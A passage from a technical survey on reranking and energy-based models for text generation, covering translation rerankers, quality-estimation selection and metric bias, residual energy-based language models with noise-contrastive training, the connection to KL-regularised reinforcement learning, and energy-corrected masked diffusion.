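This is the pairwise loss above with $s = -E$. If $\alpha$ is 10 and the BLEU grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.50 and 0.20, the loss is zero only when the better sample's energy is lower by at least 3. If the grades are 0.50 and 0.49, a difference of 0.1 is enough. Near-ties therefore have little influence on training, whereas rescaling each list to run from 0 to 1 can magnify them. The loss only compares energies between translations of the same source, so it trains the energies to rank translations, not to define a probability distribution over all of them.

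Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested two kinds of energy. The *marginal* energy $E(y)$ depends only on the translation. It can still help, because every candidate attempts to translate the same source and some of the bad ones are recognisably bad English, but it cannot detect omissions. The *joint* energy $E(x,y)$, which also takes the source as input, did better. Reranking with it gained 3.7 BLEU on IWSLT'14 German–English and 1.4 on WMT'16 English–German. The German–English gain is large for the field but closes only about a ninth of the gap to the oracle.

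### How much comes from the extra data?

Both of these rerankers started from pretrained networks larger than the base model, so they brought in knowledge that the base model never had. Vassertail and Levy (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, removed that advantage. They copied the base model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tuned the copy to predict the BLEU of the base model's own translations of its training set. The loss was pointwise. With grades and scores between 0 and 1, it is, up to a constant,

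$$\ell = -\big[g \log s + (1-g)\log(1-s)\big]$$

The five reranked candidates came from a beam search. "Combined" in the table means a weighted sum of the predicted score and the base model's average log probability per word.

| | Base model | Reranker alone | Combined | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.69 | 32.93 |
| English–Arabic | 14.56 | 14.71 | 14.75 | 17.71 |
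| English–Russian | 17.92 | 17.91 | 18.09 | 21.25 |
| Romanian–English | 33.48 | 33.96 | 34.06 | 37.50 |

The largest gain is 0.58 BLEU, and it required dozens of sampled translations per training sentence. Always picking the best candidate in each list would have gained three to five points, so the shortness of the lists doesn't by itself explain the small gains. On Romanian–English, with enough training samples, the scores correlated with the candidates' true BLEU clearly better than the base model's log probabilities did, yet the top choice hardly improved. Shen and colleagues had described this mismatch between ordering a whole list well and picking the best candidate.

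Vassertail and Levy suspected that pretraining and added data account for much of the earlier gains, noting that Lee and colleagues' gains were more modest without the back-translated data. They did not test this directly, and their set-up also differs in using a pointwise loss, small datasets and only five candidates. Lee and colleagues' comparison with the noisy channel is consistent with this explanation. The noisy channel also drew on large amounts of extra text, through its language model, and the trained reranker outperformed it by at most 0.6 BLEU. The extra text probably contributed more than the choice of loss.

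### Selecting with quality-estimation models

A *quality-estimation* model predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Lee and colleagues' earlier reranker fits this definition, since it predicts BLEU. Current models, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, instead learn from human ratings of translations. Anyone can apply them to the output of a new base model without training a reranker for it. The base model is now often a large language model.

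Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, used these rerankers on whole documents and paragraphs translated between English and Japanese. The source texts averaged about four sentences. Candidates came from three translators: a language model fine-tuned for translation, the multilingual translation model NLLB, and a commercial system. SLIDE, the best of the scorers trained on ratings, applies CometKiwi to windows of seven sentences and averages the results. They evaluated the selected translations with BLEURT-20, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The scores below are averages over the three translators.

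| Candidates | BLEURT-20 | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per added candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.41 | | |
| 2 | 52.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 53.69 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 54.55 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 55.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 55.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Each doubling of the number of candidate translations raises the score by about two thirds as much as the previous doubling. The scores had not levelled off at 32 candidates, as Mrozinski and colleagues note, but if this pattern continued, all further doublings together would add only about 0.8 points, compared with 4.1 from the first three.

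Scoring long stretches of text together worked better than scoring sentence by sentence. With 32 candidates from the fine-tuned language model, CometKiwi reached 52.48 when it scored each document as a single input and 51.48 when it scored the sentences separately, even though its developers trained it on single sentences. Sentence-by-sentence scoring requires matching each source sentence with its translation, but document translators often split or merge sentences. But on documents of 512 to 1,024 source tokens, SLIDE's gain with 32 candidates fell from 5.09 to 2.34, partly because CometKiwi and BLEURT accept at most 512 tokens.

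Extra candidates lowered translation quality when the scorer was poor. Mrozinski and colleagues prompted the language model Gemma 3 27B to list the major and minor errors in each translation and computed a score from the counts. When they used this score to select among the fine-tuned language model's translations, COMET-22, another reference-based metric, rose from 72.62 with one candidate to 72.88 with two, then fell to 71.30 with 32. A nonsensical translation could score better than a flawed but readable one, because it might receive one major error for the whole text while the readable one received several separate errors. Adding candidates made it more likely that one would be nonsense. The problem was the scoring scheme rather than Gemma, since asking Gemma for a plain score from 0 to 100 raised BLEURT-20 by 4.30 points on average with 32 candidates.

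### Up to 1,024 candidates

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 1,024 samples. It tested five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on data from WMT24, the 2024 translation competition, and used a version of CometKiwi as the scorer. On English–Chinese, scores from XCOMET, a newer, reference-based metric related to CometKiwi, rose throughout the range. For the 3-billion-parameter model, XCOMET was 70.9 with one sample, 74.7 with eight and 77.7 with 1,024. The average gain per doubling was 1.26 points up to eight samples and 0.43 after that, a slower decline than in the document experiment. BLEU was 30.4 with one sample and 31.7 with both eight and 1,024.

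The automatic measures disagreed, so human ratings matter. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, using 50 passages for each model size.

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Human reference translations averaged 73.5. The annotators' ratings show that translation quality did improve, and much more for the small models. Tan and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that small models with 1,024 samples consistently beat larger models with one. The 3B model with 1,024 samples beats the 14B model with one but remains five points below the 32B model with one, and the 14B model with 1,024 samples leads the 72B model with one by 0.4 points on 50 passages. The annotators also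 rated only the translations produced with one sample and with 1,024, so their ratings cannot show whether quality peaked in between.

The single sample is also a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues drew it at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely words. Some samples are therefore poor translations that greedy decoding would usually avoid, and part of the gain from selection comes from discarding them.

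For a given amount of computation, a larger model with fewer samples usually did better than a small model with many. The 14B model was an exception. With about eight samples, it matched or beat a single sample from the 72B model on several trained metrics, while using slightly less computation and much less memory.

For English–Icelandic, chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, fell as the number of samples grew for every model except the largest, while all the trained metrics kept rising. In one example, CometKiwi gave a garbled Icelandic sentence 0.30 when it was the only candidate. The winner among 256 candidates contained a long passage of Chinese and scored 0.41. The winner among 1,024 scored 0.80 and conveyed the meaning of the English source fairly well, but it was almost entirely in Chinese. The proxy reward rose as the translation became useless to its reader, and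 the trained metrics used to check the result did not detect the problem either.

### Metric interference

*Metric interference* occurs when researchers evaluate a system with the same metric they used to train it or select its outputs, or with a closely related one. Selected candidates score well partly because they are good and partly because the metric's errors favour them. Evaluating with the same metric counts those errors as improvement. Switching to another metric solves the problem only if its errors are different, and trained metrics tend to share architecture and training data.

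Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how far the effect extends to other metrics. They drew 128 translations per source from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected one with each of several metrics, and evaluated each selection with all the other metrics. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. Lower is better in the two MetricX columns.

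| Selected by | MetricX-QE | MetricX | CometKiwi23-XXL | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (no selection) | 1.16 | 1.58 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.35 | 0.90 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.94 | 1.43 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 |

Scores in the table rise on every trained metric, most on the metric used for selection and next most on another from the same family. They fall steeply on chrF, which counts matching character sequences. The table doesn't show whether the translations got better but used different wording from the reference, or whether the trained metrics share a mistake.

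Kovacs and colleagues collected professional-style error annotations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Selection with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding and was sometimes significantly worse, for instance with MetricX-QE on English–Malayalam. Selected translations into and from well-resourced languages tended to be more fluent, but for most language pairs the selected translations were less accurate. In one Chinese example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, scoring it better than the correct greedy translation.

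This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' human ratings, but the two studies used different baselines. Kovacs and colleagues compared selection with greedy decoding from a strong model, whose output the annotators rated above the human references. Tan and colleagues compared it with a random sample, often from a weak model, and the gains from selection shrank as the model improved. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that because language models already produce fluent translations, the metrics' mistakes now outweigh the benefit. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly.

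Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, looked at individual translations. They selected outputs with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which treats the other candidates as stand-in references and returns the candidate that scores best against them on average. When they used COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese candidates, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEURT fell from 72.9 to 72.6 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, without using a metric for selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. With COMET selection, that share was about 63%, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. The system-wide disagreement thus comes from a minority of translations. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET's scores, but by less, so evaluating with a related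 metric removes only part of the bias.

### Correcting for it

One remedy changes the selection. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates separately under each of several metrics and returned the candidate with the best average rank:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{rank}_m(y)$$

A candidate that wins because of one metric's mistake will usually rank lower under the others. The out-of-stock translation lost because other metrics scored it poorly. In the human evaluation, the best combination of metrics was significantly better than greedy decoding overall. It takes more computation because some of its metrics need references and have to compare every candidate with every other one. Each of those metrics makes about 16,000 comparisons per source. Filtering the list down to 32 candidates with quality-estimation models first reduces the computation.

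Pombal and colleagues correct the evaluation rather than the selection. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using outputs that were not selected with any metric. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores of the selected outputs with its predictions. They tested it on the WMT24 competition, where a system that selected its translations with COMET had come first in every language pair according to the automatic metrics but not according to human judges.

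MintAdjust improved only slightly on plain COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric's confidence in ranking pairs of systems matched that of human judges, with 1 as perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.8277 and MintAdjust 0.8278. Among the strongest systems, COMET scored 0.678 and MintAdjust 0.685. The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MintAdjust reached 0.851 over all systems, but averaging those metrics after rescaling them to a common range reached 0.846.

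### Metrics on very good translations

The fall from about 0.83 to 0.68 among the strongest systems is a larger problem than anything MintAdjust corrects. It means that automatic metrics are least reliable for comparing good systems with each other, which is where most current development takes place. Reference-based metrics also have the problem that the references are no longer better than the translations.

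In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the expert annotations from WMT. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when the references placed between second and ninth. Annotators had marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

Kim and colleagues then planted errors in clean references and checked whether the metrics gave an unchanged translation a lower score, as they should when the reference no longer matches the source. XCOMET and MetricX handled typing errors and added sentences well but had more trouble with names. When a reference contained the wrong person or place, XCOMET scored the translation higher than it did with the correct reference in 27% of cases, and MetricX did so in 23%. When only a small share of the names was wrong, these figures rose to 38% and 30%.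 Real reference errors are closer to this milder case, since 87% of the affected segments contain just one wrong name. Even under these two metrics, swapped names also changed the order of up to three of the 36 possible pairs of the nine translation systems.

Bad references don't affect quality-estimation models, which don't use references, but combining these models with reference-based metrics did not solve the problem. Taking the lower of the scores from XCOMET and its reference-free counterpart reduced the 38% to 21%, but did so by ignoring the reference in more than half of the segments. Kim and colleagues propose training metrics to check names against the source.

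## Residual energy-based language models

A translation reranker learns from grades, such as BLEU scores or human ratings. A scorer can also learn from ordinary text that nobody has graded, by learning to tell what people wrote from what the base model wrote. *Residual energy-based language models* use such a scorer to correct the base model's probabilities. Given an input $x$, the corrected model assigns an output $y$ the probability

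$$p_E(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the base model and $E$ is the scorer's energy. Before the division by $Z(x)$, an energy of zero leaves an output's probability as it was, and an energy of −1.1 triples it. The energy is "residual" because it only has to account for what the base model gets wrong.

The partition function is now

$$Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\exp(-E(x,y))$$

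which is the average of $\exp(-E)$ over the base model's own outputs. It is still infeasible to compute exactly, but a set of samples gives an estimate. Dai and Du point out that any energy-based model can take this form, by adding $\log p$ to its energy, so the form doesn't change which distributions a model can represent. With a good base model, however, it makes training and sampling much easier.

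### Earlier models of whole sentences

Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu proposed whole-sentence exponential models in 2001. They started from an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, and multiplied each sentence's probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of the sentence's features.

Wang and Ou (2017), in *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation*, used neural networks for both the base model, which read from left to right, and the scorer, which read in both directions. They reranked 100-best lists from a speech recogniser. On real recordings, the word error rate was 5.70% with the base model and 5.68% with the corrected model. Combining the base model with an n-gram model gave 5.71%, and adding the corrected model to that combination lowered the rate to 5.44%. The corrected model helped mainly because its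 errors differed from those of the other two.

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, tested whether features of the whole output could make up for scarce training data. They used strings of 30 binary digits, and most or all of the strings contained a particular substring. The smallest training set had 500 strings. They gave the scorer a feature recording whether the substring was present, along with several irrelevant features, and adjusted the features' weights until each feature was as common under the corrected model as in the data. They then sampled from the corrected model and trained a new left-to-right network on the samples. When data were scarce, the new network had a lower perplexity than the base model.

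### Training as classification

The standard way to train a probability model is to raise the probability it assigns to the training data. For an energy-based model, each such update requires samples from the corrected model. Gibbs sampling can produce them, but it redraws one token at a time and must run the scorer once for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Deng and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 40-token outputs, so redrawing every token in an output once would take about two million runs.

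Deng and colleagues avoided this with *noise-contrastive estimation*, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. It replaces the original problem with a classification problem. Suppose that, for a given opening passage, a fair coin decides whether the continuation comes from a person or from the base model. If people wrote according to $p_E$, Bayes' rule would give the probability that a continuation $y$ is human:

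$$P(\text{human} \mid y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y) + p(y)}$$

Assume for now that $Z$ is 1, so that $p_E = p\,e^{-E}$. The base model's probability then appears in every term and cancels:

$$P(\text{human} \mid y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-E(y)}}{p(y)\,e^{-E(y)} + p(y)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{E(y)}}$$

This is an ordinary classifier whose log odds are $-E$. Training maximises the average log probability that it gives to the right answer, over human continuations $y_+$ and base-model continuations $y_-$:

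$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y_+}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{E(y_+)}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y_-}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E(y_-)}}\right]$$

Computing $J$ doesn't require the base model's probabilities or samples from the corrected model, so Deng and colleagues could generate all the machine-written continuations before training began.

The cancellation happens only because the machine-written examples come from the base model. Wang and Ou drew theirs from an n-gram model, so their classifier needed the probabilities under both models. They also learned $\log Z$ as a separate parameter for each sentence length. They tested this on English words of up to three letters, for which they could compute $Z$ exactly, and the learned values converged to the true ones.

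To see why the best classifier recovers human writing, let $h(y)$ be the probability that a person writes $y$, and let $c$ be the classifier's probability that $y$ is human. This continuation contributes $h \log c + p \log(1-c)$ to $J$. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$, which is $h/c - p/(1-c)$, to zero gives $c = h/(h+p)$. Since $c$ is also $1/(1+e^E)$,

$$e^{-E(y)} = \frac{h(y)}{p(y)} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p(y)\,e^{-E(y)} = h(y)$$

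If the base model writes a repetitive sentence ten times as often as people do, the sentence's ideal energy is log 10, or about 2.3, and the classifier should assign it a 1 in 11 chance of being human-written. At this optimum, the corrected probabilities equal the human ones, which add up to 1, so $Z$ is 1. Reaching this optimum requires unlimited data, a scorer flexible enough to represent the ideal energy for every opening passage, and a base model that gives some probability to everything people write. No real training run meets these conditions, so $Z$ still has to be estimated after training.

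### Sampling and resampling

Deng and colleagues generate text by resampling complete continuations from the base model, using $-E$ as the score. The next table shows a worked example with four continuations of a news story and invented energies.

| Continuation | Energy | exp(−E) | Classifier's probability of "human" | Chance of being returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 2.72 | 73% | 52% |
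| B | −0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 32% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.82 | 45% | 16% |
| D, which repeats itself | 4.0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.4% |

The third column gives the classifier's odds that a human wrote the text. It leaves out the base model's probability because a continuation that is twice as likely is already sampled twice as often. The noisy-channel score had to include $\log p(y \mid x)$ because each candidate appears only once in an n-best list, however likely it is. Compared with picking a candidate at random, resampling roughly doubles A's chance and divides D's by about 70.

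Deng and colleagues also restricted the base model to its ten most likely tokens at each step. This gives better candidates, but as the number of samples grows, the distribution of returned text approaches a corrected version of the restricted model's distribution, not the original model's. They drew 10,000 candidates for each output, so the base model generated 400,000 tokens for each 40-token output.

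They call this efficient, but it is efficient only compared with applying the correction token by token. They tried that for a few passages, and choosing one token took 1.28 million completions, 10,000 for each of 128 possible next tokens. After one passage ending in "a legally binding and", the base model gave a probability of 0.39 to repeating "binding" and 0.33 to repeating "legally". The correction lowered these to 0.18 and 0.17. Repetition is a common sign of machine-written text, so completions that begin this way get higher energies.

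### Estimating log Z

Resampling doesn't require $Z$, but comparing the corrected model's perplexity with that of ordinary language models does. From n samples of the base model, the natural estimate of $\log Z$ is

$$T_n = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(-E(y_i))\Big)$$

For the four continuations above, the average of $\exp(-E)$ is 1.301 and $T_4$ is 0.263. This estimate is too low on average, because overestimating $Z$ by some amount raises the logarithm less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. When n is large,

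$$\mathbb{E}[T_n] \approx \log Z - \frac{a}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{-E})}{2Z^2}$$

An estimate that errs in the other direction comes from combining $T_n$ with $T_{n-1}$:

$$U_n = (2n-1)\,T_n - 2(n-1)\,T_{n-1}$$

The two multipliers differ by one, which leaves a single $\log Z$. The error terms add up to $-a(2n-1)/n + 2a = +a/n$, so on average $\log Z$ lies between $T_n$ and $U_n$. (Deng and colleagues' theorem has $Z$ in some places where they mean $\log Z$.) To get $T_{n-1}$ without new samples, they leave out each sample in turn and average the results. In the example this gives 0.227, so $U_4$ is 7 × 0.263 − 6 × 0.227, or 0.48. The estimated range for $\log Z$ is therefore 0.26 to 0.48.

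The derivation ignores terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. The lower bound holds on average for any $n$ because the logarithm is concave, but the upper bound holds only when $n is large enough for the ignored terms not to matter. Suppose that 999 outputs in 1,000 have $\exp(-E) = 0.5$ and the remaining one has 500.5, so that $Z$ is 1 and $\log Z$ is 0. About 90% of sets of 100 samples contain no rare output. In those sets, $T_n$ and $U_n$ both equal log 0.5, or −0.69, so the bounds are identical but wrong. Even averaged over all sets of 100, $U_n$ is about −0.19, which is below the true value of 0, so it is not an upper bound.

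Underestimating $\log Z$ makes the model look better than it is, because it overstates the probability of every text and so lowers the estimated perplexity. Deng and colleagues used 100,000 samples, and their upper estimate of perplexity was stable beyond about 20,000, but they warn that bias may remain even where the bounds have nearly met. The last token of a continuation was the one case they could check exactly, because no tokens follow it and they could sum over the whole vocabulary. The estimates there agreed closely with the exact values.

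### Perplexity and human preference

Deng and colleagues used CC-News, which has about 16 billion words of news, and the Toronto Book Corpus, which has half a billion words of fiction. Given 120 tokens, the models generated the next 40. Because the scorer adds parameters, the comparison included two larger baselines to make it fair. One was a single left-to-right model twice the size of the base model. The other multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a second left-to-right model at every token and renormalised the product.

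The table gives test perplexity on CC-News for a base model with 12 layers and a deeper one with 24.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 203 | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| Base model with second left-to-right model | 406 | 16.17 | 14.89 |
| Single larger model | 408 | 15.74 | 13.92 |
| Base model with left-to-right energy | 406 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Base model with bidirectional energy | 328 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
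| Base model with larger bidirectional energy | 406 | not reported | 12.4 |

A scorer that reads only from left to right barely improves on a single language model of the same size, while one that reads in both directions lowers perplexity by roughly another point with fewer parameters. On this corpus, most of the advantage over a larger language model came from reading in both directions, and little came from scoring the output as a whole. The results on fiction are less clear, because the larger 24-layer model did no better than its base model (18.24 against 18.14), but a left-to-right scorer lowered perplexity to about 17.5.

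The smaller bidirectional energy function reduced perplexity by 17% for the 12-layer model and by 13% for the stronger 24-layer model. Initializing the energy function from RoBERTa-Large, a bidirectional network pretrained on other text, lowered the perplexities further, to about 14.0 and 12.1. Part of that additional gain comes from the extra data, as with the pretrained translation rerankers.

Deng and colleagues took 333 passages from CC-News and asked three crowd workers to choose between two continuations of each. The workers preferred the model with a bidirectional energy to the purely left-to-right models 56% to 60% of the time. With a left-to-right energy, the rate was 50% to 53%, which could be chance. The workers also didn't clearly prefer the larger language model to the base model, although the larger model's perplexity was almost two points lower. Deng and colleagues suspect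 that left-to-right models and scorers leave flaws that readers easily notice.

In a further comparison, workers preferred the real continuation to the strongest corrected model's in 55% of cases. This doesn't show that the model wrote almost as well as people, because the text was only 40 tokens long and workers needed an accuracy of just over two thirds at telling real continuations from generated ones to qualify.

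### Do the energies generalise?

A scorer trained against one base model might learn only that model's quirks. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* by having scorers classify text from generators not used in training. The next table shows how accurate a left-to-right scorer is, compared with 50% for guessing, when the generator's design stays the same but the type of text changes.

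| Scorer trained on | Books | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

Scorers do much worse on a type of text they weren't trained on, but training on all three types removes most of the problem. When Bakhtin and colleagues used the generator's own log probability instead of a scorer to classify texts, accuracy was between 50.5% and 57.1%. The generator's probabilities therefore contain hardly any of the information the scorer uses, which explains how a scorer no larger than the base model can improve it.

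Changing the generator's design reduced accuracy less, especially when the training examples came from the stronger generator. On Wikipedia text, a scorer trained against a small Transformer was 87.9% accurate on that kind of generator and 86.5% accurate on a convolutional network with slightly worse perplexity. The accuracy of a scorer trained against the convolutional network fell from 92.9% to 81.2% when it was tested on the Transformer.

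The hardest test changed both the text and the generator. Bakhtin and colleagues applied a bidirectional scorer, trained on all three types of text, to the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. The scorer was 79% to 93% accurate when GPT-2 sampled only from its most likely tokens, but 55% to 66% when GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution.

They also tested the resampled text with a scorer that had not been used to select it. This separate classifier, trained against other generators, labeled 17.8% of the base model's continuations and 31.8% of the corrected model's as human-written. That is some evidence of real improvement, but the human preferences are better evidence because the classifier was trained on the same task with overlapping text and may share some of the selecting scorer's errors, as related translation metrics do.

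### Limits

The energies are meaningful only for text that the base model might plausibly write. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced and swapped words in genuine Wikipedia passages and found that this lowered the average energy, wrongly indicating that the text was more likely to be human. Random text also received lower energies than real text. When they changed five words in a generated biography of an actor, so that one sentence began "After Health with a degree in edited", the classifier's probability that the passage was human rose from 32% to 50%.

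The scorer's training data contained no such text, because the base model hardly ever produces it. The five changes raised the base model's perplexity on the biography from 21 to 117, so the product of the two models still gives the damaged version a low probability. The energy is not a usable measure of quality without the base model.

The training objective treats human and machine-written examples symmetrically, so a scorer can reduce its errors by learning the regularities of either. Machine text has simpler regularities, so Deng and colleagues expect the scorer to learn mostly the faults of generated text, and resampling to work mostly by removing the worst samples. For one article about detox diets, the sample with the highest energy listed "nuts like walnuts, walnuts and walnuts" among the foods that contain toxins. Resampled text contained slightly fewer repeated phrases than the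 base model's text, but more than human text.

An output with probability zero under the base model still has probability zero after the energy correction. Very unlikely outputs are possible in principle but are rarely sampled in practice. If one continuation in a million is good, 10,000 samples will include a good one about 1% of the time. In the experiments of Parshakova and colleagues, the required substring occurs in between 0.1% and 1% of random strings, so a base model that had learned nothing would need 100 to 1,000 attempts on average for each acceptable string. One of their training procedures retrains the base model on the accepted strings as they accumulate, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

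A weak base model also leads to a poor scorer. Dai and Du explain that a classifier can succeed without learning much about real data when the machine-written examples are easy to spot.

### Reward maximisation leads to the same model

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single input, the aim is to find the distribution $q$ that maximises

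$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence must earn to be worthwhile. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$-\beta \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but dividing it by its total $Z$ makes it one. Call the result $p^*$. The objective becomes

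$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The second term does not depend on $q$. The first is never positive and is zero only when $q = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible $q$. It is a residual energy-based model with $E = -r/\beta$. Resampling the base model's outputs with weights $e^{r/\beta}$ approximates $p^*$, which is also the target of reinforcement learning. Resampling must be repeated for every output, whereas reinforcement learning does this computation once, during training.

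Any reward model can therefore serve as an energy, and the energy of Deng and colleagues can serve as a reward equal to the log odds that a person wrote the text, with $\beta = 1$. With a perfect classifier, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly, and a smaller $\beta$ would overcorrect. A preference reward has no comparable basis for choosing $\beta$. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

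Dai and Du use the identity to connect several methods. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

and since $Z$ is the same for all outputs to one input, it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. *Direct preference optimisation* relies on this to train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. In energy terms, it lowers the energy of the preferred output and raises that of the rejected one.

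When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p^*$ approaches the base model's distribution over correct answers as $\beta$ approaches zero. Drawing outputs from the base model until one is correct gives an exact sample from that limit. The average number of draws is one divided by the base model's probability of being correct.

The reward can be the base model's own log probability. The corrected model then raises every output's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and renormalises. In the earlier example, first token A had one completion with probability 0.4 and B had three with 0.2 each. Setting $\beta = 1$ squares these values, so before renormalising A's total is 0.16 and B's is 0.12, which makes A the more likely first token. Dai and Du report that Karan and Du sampled from such sharpened distributions and got reasoning accuracy comparable to that of reinforcement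 learning, without a verifier or further training.

The classifier method also works when the base model is available only through a commercial API that returns text without probabilities. BBox-Adapter, which Dai and Du describe, trains a small language model as the energy function. It uses a variant of noise-contrastive estimation in which the scorer must pick out the desirable response from among the base model's own. The base model's unknown probabilities cancel here too.

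Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, apply the identity to a model that repeatedly revises its answer. They assume that the reward for changing answer $f$ into answer $g$ is the difference in quality $h(g) - h(f)$, and that the base model's preference for going from $f$ to $g$ over the reverse depends only on how common the two answers are. If training also reaches the exact optimum, the probabilities $T$ of moving between the two answers satisfy

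$$\frac{T(g \mid f)}{T(f \mid g)} = \exp\big(V(f) - V(g)\big)$$

for a single function $V$, which physicists would call a potential. With each revision, the distribution of answers then moves closer to a fixed distribution that favours low $V$, or at least never further away. If each revision also lowers $V$ by at least $\gamma$ on average until the answer reaches a target level, the expected number of revisions is at most the starting value of $V$ minus its minimum, divided by $\gamma$.

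A low $V$ does not simply mean a good answer. Working through the algebra gives

$$V(s) = -\frac{2h(s)}{\beta} - \log p_{\text{data}}(s) - \log Z(s)$$

Tan and Hong write $h$ where their assumptions imply $2h$, but this doesn't affect the main result. The middle term is lower for common answers, so repeated revision can settle on a common but mediocre one. The assumptions are also strong, since real training only approximates the optimum and a reward model's scores need not reduce to differences in one underlying quality.

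## Energy functions in diffusion and recurrent models

Deng and colleagues applied their residual energy only after the base model had generated complete outputs, so they could use it to choose among outputs but not to improve them. In newer models, an energy also helps produce the candidates. Some use it to correct a text repeatedly while it is still incomplete. Others use its gradient to move an answer towards lower energy.

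### Masked diffusion

Most language models write from left to right. A *masked diffusion* model starts from a sequence of only mask symbols. At each step, a network that reads in both directions predicts all the masked tokens at once. The system keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats until no masks remain. It can therefore write 1,024 tokens in, for example, 256 steps.

The drawback is that the network predicts a separate distribution for each position, and the system samples from each one independently. Suppose a text reads "She flew to", followed by two masks, and the only possible endings are "New York" and "Los Angeles", which are equally likely. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first position, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Independent sampling then produces "New Angeles" or "Los York"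 half the time. Taking more steps reduces such errors, because the system fixes fewer tokens at once, but it also slows generation.

*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) corrects each diffusion step with a residual energy over the full sequence. The diffusion model's prediction $\mu(x_0 \mid x_t)$ serves as the base model, where $x_t$ is the partly masked text and $x_0$ is a complete version of it.

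At each step, the system draws k complete guesses from $\mu$, resamples one according to its energy, masks part of it again and continues. This is importance sampling, which Deng and colleagues applied once, to finished outputs. In the example, if the energy rules out mixed names, the system selects one only when all k guesses are mixed. The probability of this is 50% with one guess, 25% with two and 6% with four.

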